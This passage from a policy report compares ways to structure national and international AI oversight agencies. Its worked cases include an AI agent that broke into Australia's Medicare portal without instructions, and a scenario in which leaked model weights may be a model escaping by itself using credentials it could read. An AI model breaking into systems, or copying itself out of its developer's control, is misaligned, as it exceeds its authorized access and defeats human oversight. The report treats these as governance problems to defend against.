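Politics often divides oversight among agencies without anyone planning it. Freeman and Rossi (2012) explain in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that congressional committees, agency staff and interest groups defend the division once Congress has made it. After the 2008 financial crisis, some reformers wanted to merge the US regulators of securities and futures, but Congress kept them separate. Few agencies oversee AI so far, so a government that wants to combine them will probably find it easier now than in ten years.

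One agency can also have a department for each risk. A shared intake desk assigns each report to a department, and the other departments can read the file unless it contains restricted secrets. The agency's head settles disputes. Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 plan for a government-run AI project comes close to this, since one leadership would handle all three risks.

The US Department of Homeland Security shows the limits of merging agencies. Congress formed it from more than 40 agencies after the September 2001 attacks, but disputes over drug trafficking cases continued. The Government Accountability Office found that the arrangements for handling these cases could lead investigators to duplicate each other's work and endanger officers. Freeman and Rossi argue that merging regulators may only move a coordination problem inside the new organization.

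In the shared-services design, separate authorities keep their own legal powers and judge their own cases. They share a testing laboratory, an office that receives all incident reports, and a database that shows each official only the files they are allowed to see. The office alerts every authority that a report might concern, and one of them takes the lead.

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for testing. It explicitly gives the US government the job of evaluating both what hostile people and states could do with the most advanced models and the danger of losing control of a misaligned one. "One or more" lead institutions would do the most sensitive work on both. The phrase leaves open whether the two kinds of test would share a laboratory, but the plan builds on the existing British and American institutes.

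Zelikow and colleagues would keep these testers apart from the regulators. The testers have to work inside companies, protect trade secrets and use classified information, while regulators answer to other interests and follow their own procedures. The testers also shouldn't decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its dangers, which is a task for democratic government. The drawback is that a regulator would have to act on tests it did not run, so it would need staff who understand the results well enough to question them.

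The laboratory would itself be dangerous, because its staff would train some models specifically to do harm in order to learn what enemies could build. Zelikow and colleagues accept that the government would have to regulate this work as it regulates research on the most dangerous germs. The danger is another reason for the authorities to share one laboratory.

### The Medicare breach under each design

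If Australia had already had an AI overseer when OpenAI reported the Medicare breach in September 2026, the breach would have been a hard case because it looked minor, with no known exposure of personal information.

A single oversight agency would have called the national cyber center and the agency that runs Medicare on the first day, and asked OpenAI why its agent had broken in. But if its staff were also handling a wave of AI fraud with thousands of victims, they might never finish studying a breach that seemed to have harmed no one.

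Separate agencies would have done worse at the start. OpenAI described the breach as a security vulnerability, so it would probably have reported it to the misuse agency. That agency would have looked for a malicious user, found none and perhaps closed the case once the portal was secure. The agency responsible for loss of control might have learned of the breach from the news.

In an agency with departments, the loss-of-control department would have had time for such a case, provided the intake desk sent it there. The desk could have misdirected it if the intake form listed only "cyberattack" and "data breach" as categories. If authorities had shared services, they would all have received the same alert, and their common laboratory could have tested whether the agent would do it again.

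However, a better structure would have saved only a few days, because most of the delay came before OpenAI wrote to Australia. The table shows what different changes could have achieved.

| Change | Days from the breach until the coordinator knows |
|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| Government passes the news on in one day | 84 |
| Company must report within 15 days of discovery | 78 |
| Both | 70 |
| Both, and the company discovers the breach within a week | 23 |

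A duty to monitor agents would thus have helped far more than any reorganization of the government. The government's structure would have mattered more for how officials responded once they knew.

### A theft that might be an escape

Suppose a developer's traffic monitor detects that a copy of an unreleased model's weights has gone to a rented server abroad. The transfer used an engineer's password, which the company's AI agents could also read. The culprit may be a foreign spy, the engineer or one of the agents.

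In each case, the first steps are to preserve the logs, block outgoing traffic and ask the server's owner to freeze the copy. Suspending the company's agents is more controversial, because it stops much of the company's work and is pointless if a spy took the weights.

Suspending the agents can still be the right order. Suppose investigators put the chance of an escape at 20%, a day without agents costs the company $10 million, and letting them run after an escape would cause $200 million of further damage on average. Leaving them on would then cause $40 million of expected damage, four times the cost of suspending them for a day. An agency with power only over thefts could not order the suspension.

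A single agency could order all four steps at once. But on Sunday, when its investigators need intelligence about foreign spies, the intelligence services may refuse to share it if everyone in the agency can see every file.

If the agencies were separate, the proliferation agency would have security-cleared staff, and the company would probably call it first because it would prefer the incident to be a theft rather than an escape. That agency would then have to reach someone at the loss-of-control agency outside office hours. A single agency with departments avoids this problem if its head, or a deputy with full powers, is on call at those times. A small group of cleared staff could handle the intelligence while others examine the AI agents.

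With shared services, the intake office would alert the duty officers of all the authorities at the same time, but the alert wouldn't give anyone the power to act. The law would have to let one authority issue emergency orders outside its usual subject for a few days. Otherwise, the authorities would lose hours agreeing on who may do what.

The table compares the designs on the four tests that apply within a country.

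| Design | Access to evidence | Rare risks | Boundary cases | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agency, pooled staff | Good: one legal right covers all records | Poor: frequent misuse cases take staff time | Good: no handover | Poor: many people can see each file |
| Separate agencies | Mixed: each has to obtain the same records | Good if the budget survives quiet years | Poor | Good: small, cleared staffs |
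| Agency with departments | Good: one legal right | Fair; good if the law fixes each budget | Fair: the head can settle disputes | Fair: depends on internal limits |
| Separate authorities, shared services | Good for tests and incidents, mixed for other records | Good, though urgent cases may crowd the laboratory | Fair; good with an emergency lead | Mixed: a shared database attracts spies |

Departments and shared services do about equally well, and the choice depends largely on which failure a government fears more. The head of a combined agency can settle a dispute within an hour, but can also quietly move the loss-of-control staff to other work. Nobody can easily do either when the authorities are separate.

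### Tools that link separate bodies

Governments can connect separate agencies in many ways. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* notes that the average US law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, and that agencies do most joint policymaking by choice. Voluntary contact can work well. Freeman and Rossi describe officials from several departments who met regularly over lunch for 25 years to discuss common problems. But such contacts depend on particular people, who may have retired by the time a runaway AI agent appears.

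#### A duty to consult

A legislature can impose weaker or stronger requirements for one agency to consult another. The American examples below come from Freeman and Rossi, and the last column applies them to an agency responsible for AI misuse that wants to change how developers train their models.

| Requirement | American example | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| May consult | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may consult any federal agency about a new pesticide | The misuse agency may ask the loss-of-control agency for advice |
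| Must consult | Agencies must consult wildlife officials about major actions that could threaten protected species | It must ask before it issues the order |
| Must reply in public | The EPA must publish timely comments from two other departments on its pesticide rules, with its reply | It must publish its reasons for rejecting advice, without the secrets |
| Must normally follow the advice | The federal energy regulator may reject advice on hydropower licenses only if it conflicts with the law | It must follow the advice unless this would break another legal duty |
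| Must obtain consent | The Interior Department needs the EPA's consent to rules on coal-mining waste | It cannot issue the order alone |

A duty can be stronger in practice than it is formally. Consultation about protected species, for example, works almost like a veto, because an agency that ignores the advice risks penalties and losing in court.

Requiring one agency to get the other's consent suits slow decisions with lasting effects, such as a permanent rule on training a model's written reasoning, where the two agencies' aims can conflict. A veto would be dangerous when an AI agent is attacking a hospital, so the law could let one agency act at once and consult the other the next day.

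One body could also set a limit that the others have to respect. In the United States, the EPA sets standards for radioactive releases from nuclear waste repositories, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing decisions may not conflict with them. An AI authority could similarly set minimum security requirements for model weights, which every other authority would have to apply when approving a model.

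#### Agreements, inspections and a lead agency

Agencies often divide their work in a memorandum of understanding. In 1954 the US Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission agreed that normally only one of them would act against a company over its prescription drug advertising. Two AI agencies could use a memorandum to agree on how quickly they hand over logs and which of them speaks to the company. Courts generally can't enforce these agreements, so they work poorly between agencies that distrust each other.

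Joint inspections let two authorities examine the same computers at the same time, before anyone overwrites the logs. The company prepares once, and an inspector who finds something outside their own field can show it to a colleague on the spot. Each inspector still needs separate legal authority, so the inspectors should agree beforehand on who may copy which records.

A lead agency coordinates the others during an incident. A 2016 US presidential directive assigned leads for major cyberattacks by task. The FBI led the pursuit of the attackers, and the Department of Homeland Security led help for victims. Choosing leads by task would suit the Saturday-night theft better than choosing them by type of risk, because the tasks are clear long before the cause is. One authority could secure the company's systems while another traced the copy.

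A lead agency's emergency powers are easier to accept if they cover only steps it can reverse, such as suspending agents or preserving logs. Fines and permanent bans can wait for the authority that normally decides them.

#### Shared reporting

A shared incident office depends on companies reporting incidents. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, the AI auditor Anna August (2026) wants the law to require registration of the most advanced models before deployment, incident reports by a fixed deadline, and independent audits that include testing environments. In one case from August's own work, a university's chatbot, meant to answer general questions, had begun opening students' personal records. Engineers noticed this in the access logs and fixed it, but nobody officially recorded the incident.

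August calls this a near miss and notes that the EU's AI Act would not require the university to report it. Near misses are especially useful for studying rare risks because they can reveal a pattern before anyone gets hurt. They are also numerous. August writes that by late September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. At 20 minutes each, reading 30,000 reports would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six people. If three agencies each read every report, they would need about 18 people.

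The report form should ask what the system did, whether anyone had told it to do so, whom it affected and whether it can still act, rather than ask the company to name the risk. If OpenAI had answered those questions about Medicare, a reader would have seen that an agent had broken in without instructions, regardless of the subject line. One of the works in Hatz's review also recommends that developers decide in advance which events they have to report.

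#### When links do harm

Shah (2018) warns in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that laws requiring agencies to work together can blur responsibility within the executive branch. If two AI authorities jointly halt a training run by mistake, each can blame the other.

Separate institutions should handle some oversight tasks. In American workplace safety, one body sets standards and inspects employers, and a separate commission hears cases against those accused of breaking the standards. Freeman and Rossi regard this as a clear case where closer coordination is generally undesirable, because it could make the judges less impartial. For the same reason, a shared AI laboratory should not also decide a company's appeal against its findings.

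### International designs

The founders of an international overseer have to persuade governments to admit inspectors, share secrets and accept decisions they may dislike. The founders cannot start with a statute and then add the links the overseer needs.

#### An IAEA for AI

The best-known proposal is a single agency modeled on the IAEA. In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders suggested one for "superintelligence", according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The UN secretary-general soon backed the idea. Companies and governments that developed AI beyond a certain capability would have to accept inspections, audits and limits on deployment. Because the threshold would be based on capability, the same inspectors would cover both misuse and loss of control.

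In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) values such an agency mainly for verification and for an emergency center that could spread warnings and arrange help. Enforcement is the weak part. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can send inspectors at 12 hours' notice, and in 2021 it suspended some of Syria's membership privileges. But the UN Security Council did not impose tougher measures, because Russia supported Syria. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, two years after it took effect.

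Wasil thinks such agreements could still be useful, because one that holds for a few decades could give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI. On this view, an international agency is worth having even if a major power eventually leaves, though the benefit depends on how researchers use that time.

#### Institutions by function

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) divide the work by function instead of by risk. They list eight functions, such as setting standards and giving countries access to AI, and group them into four possible institutions. They chose these groups because the functions in each support one another and existing organizations already combine them.

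| Institution | Main work | A precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on | The UN's climate panel | Little research; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps check compliance | The international civil aviation body | Persuading states to join; keeping up with AI |
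| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | The vaccine alliance Gavi | Spreading dangerous technology |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers and computing power together | The physics laboratory CERN | Access to models; taking experts from companies |

The Governance Organization would deal with both misuse and accidents, including systems failing to act as intended. Ho and colleagues argue that many of the same rules for developing and releasing models reduce both dangers, and that both have effects across borders. The organization might also control chips and other inputs, and would then cover all three risks.

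States would need a reason to join. Ho and colleagues suggest giving members access to advanced AI or computing power, or restricting AI imports from countries that lack the organization's approval. They compare the import restrictions to the way states keep out flights from places without international aviation certification. Rivals would still fear that inspectors might learn their secrets, so the organization might monitor large training runs automatically.

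It could also begin with a few countries if a danger were urgent. Ho and colleagues warn that a small group makes decisions more easily but may find it harder to add members later.

#### Several bodies with different members

Klein and Patrick, in their Carnegie Endowment paper, expect a regime complex, in which several institutions overlap and none has authority over the rest. They argue that this suits AI because governments have to make progress on several subjects at once, each may need different members, and voluntary arrangements can start before anyone has ratified a treaty. They also admit that a regime complex can leave gaps, duplicate work and let dissatisfied states set up rival bodies. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, likewise want to strengthen the weak collection of institutions that already exists.

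Under this approach, a separate body could handle proliferation. Chip exporters could form a group like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, since few countries control the supply. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes a dilemma: Western governments would be denying China important technology while asking it to behave responsibly. China might respond by forming its own alliances. The group would also have much less control over models than over chips.

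Zelikow and colleagues propose three circles of membership. The innermost would be a defense coalition that would start with Britain and the United States and add allies one at a time. It would test the most dangerous capabilities and develop countermeasures. A wider circle would include a suppliers' group for computing hardware and a network of national AI institutes. The widest would share scientific findings with the rest of the world. Each country would receive only what the coalition could safely tell it.

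The coalition passes the secrecy test more easily than a universal agency would. Zelikow and colleagues also doubt that a universal agreement could come quickly, since the Americans and Soviets needed 18 years to reach their first nuclear arms agreement. They would welcome China into the suppliers' group if it founded an AI safety institute, and China has since founded one in the form of a research network. But their goal is "securing democratic advantage", so China has an obvious reason to distrust even the outer circles.

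#### Whether states would join

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, supported a 2025 call for international limits on AI. The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN to Establish Binding Global AI* reports that the campaign listed self-replicating AI and lethal autonomous weapons among the things governments might ban. The list covers both a route to loss of control (self-replication) and a harmful use (autonomous weapons). The campaign did not propose specific laws.

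Robinson and Üzümcü (September 2026) argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world had governed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and had to do the same for AI. The two precedents suggest different institutions, since nuclear inspectors verify binding commitments while health officials mostly depend on governments to report outbreaks. The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes Robinson, see "an essential role" for the United Nations.

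The governments that matter most are less eager. Transformer said in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* that the 2025 call would probably change little, "largely due to American opposition". When leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination in September 2026, Aguirre welcomed this in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) but wanted practical solutions. Chatham House argues in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. The agent intrusions of 2026 were apparently not a large enough crisis, since the US–China incident channel that followed falls well short of a treaty with inspectors.

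| Design | Nearest international proposal | Willingness of states to join | Main weakness on the other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agency | An IAEA for AI | Low: members must accept every kind of inspection | Secrecy, because rivals would share the staff |
| Separate bodies by risk | A suppliers' group for chips, with other bodies for other risks | High among allies, low in countries the controls target | Boundary cases |
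| One organization with departments | A governance organization that offers each kind of inspection as an optional agreement | Medium: a state can accept chip counts and refuse model tests | Rare risks, if members pay only for the work they like |
| Separate bodies with shared services | Inner and outer circles that exchange incident reports | Fairly high, since each state can join a suitable circle | Evidence from countries outside the inner circle |

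#### The two cases across borders

The Medicare breach involved an American company and an Australian victim, so even a perfect American overseer would have had to reach the right person in Canberra. An IAEA-style emergency center could have passed the warning on, as could a shared incident office that belonged to no single treaty. Such an office would need 50 contact points to serve 50 countries, while connecting every pair of countries directly would take 1,225 links. Separate bodies for each risk would each have to maintain a list of contacts, but one organization could keep a single list if all its departments used the same emergency desk.

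Missing model weights are a harder case because investigators may not know whether a state stole them or the model escaped by itself. If a member state ordered a theft, an agency open to all countries might alert that state to the investigation, whether or not the agency had separate departments for misuse and misalignment. A defense coalition could keep the investigation secret, but if the model had escaped, the coalition would want help from every country where a copy might be running. Separate treaty bodies for misuse and misalignment would first have to agree on what had happened.

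Since nobody knows on the first night what caused the leak, the initial alert could go to all countries but contain only the server's address and a digital fingerprint of the model file, which lets a data center recognize an exact copy without seeing the weights. The coalition would withhold the details of how the copy got out. A thief could defeat the fingerprint by altering the file slightly, so the alert would have to reach data centers within hours.
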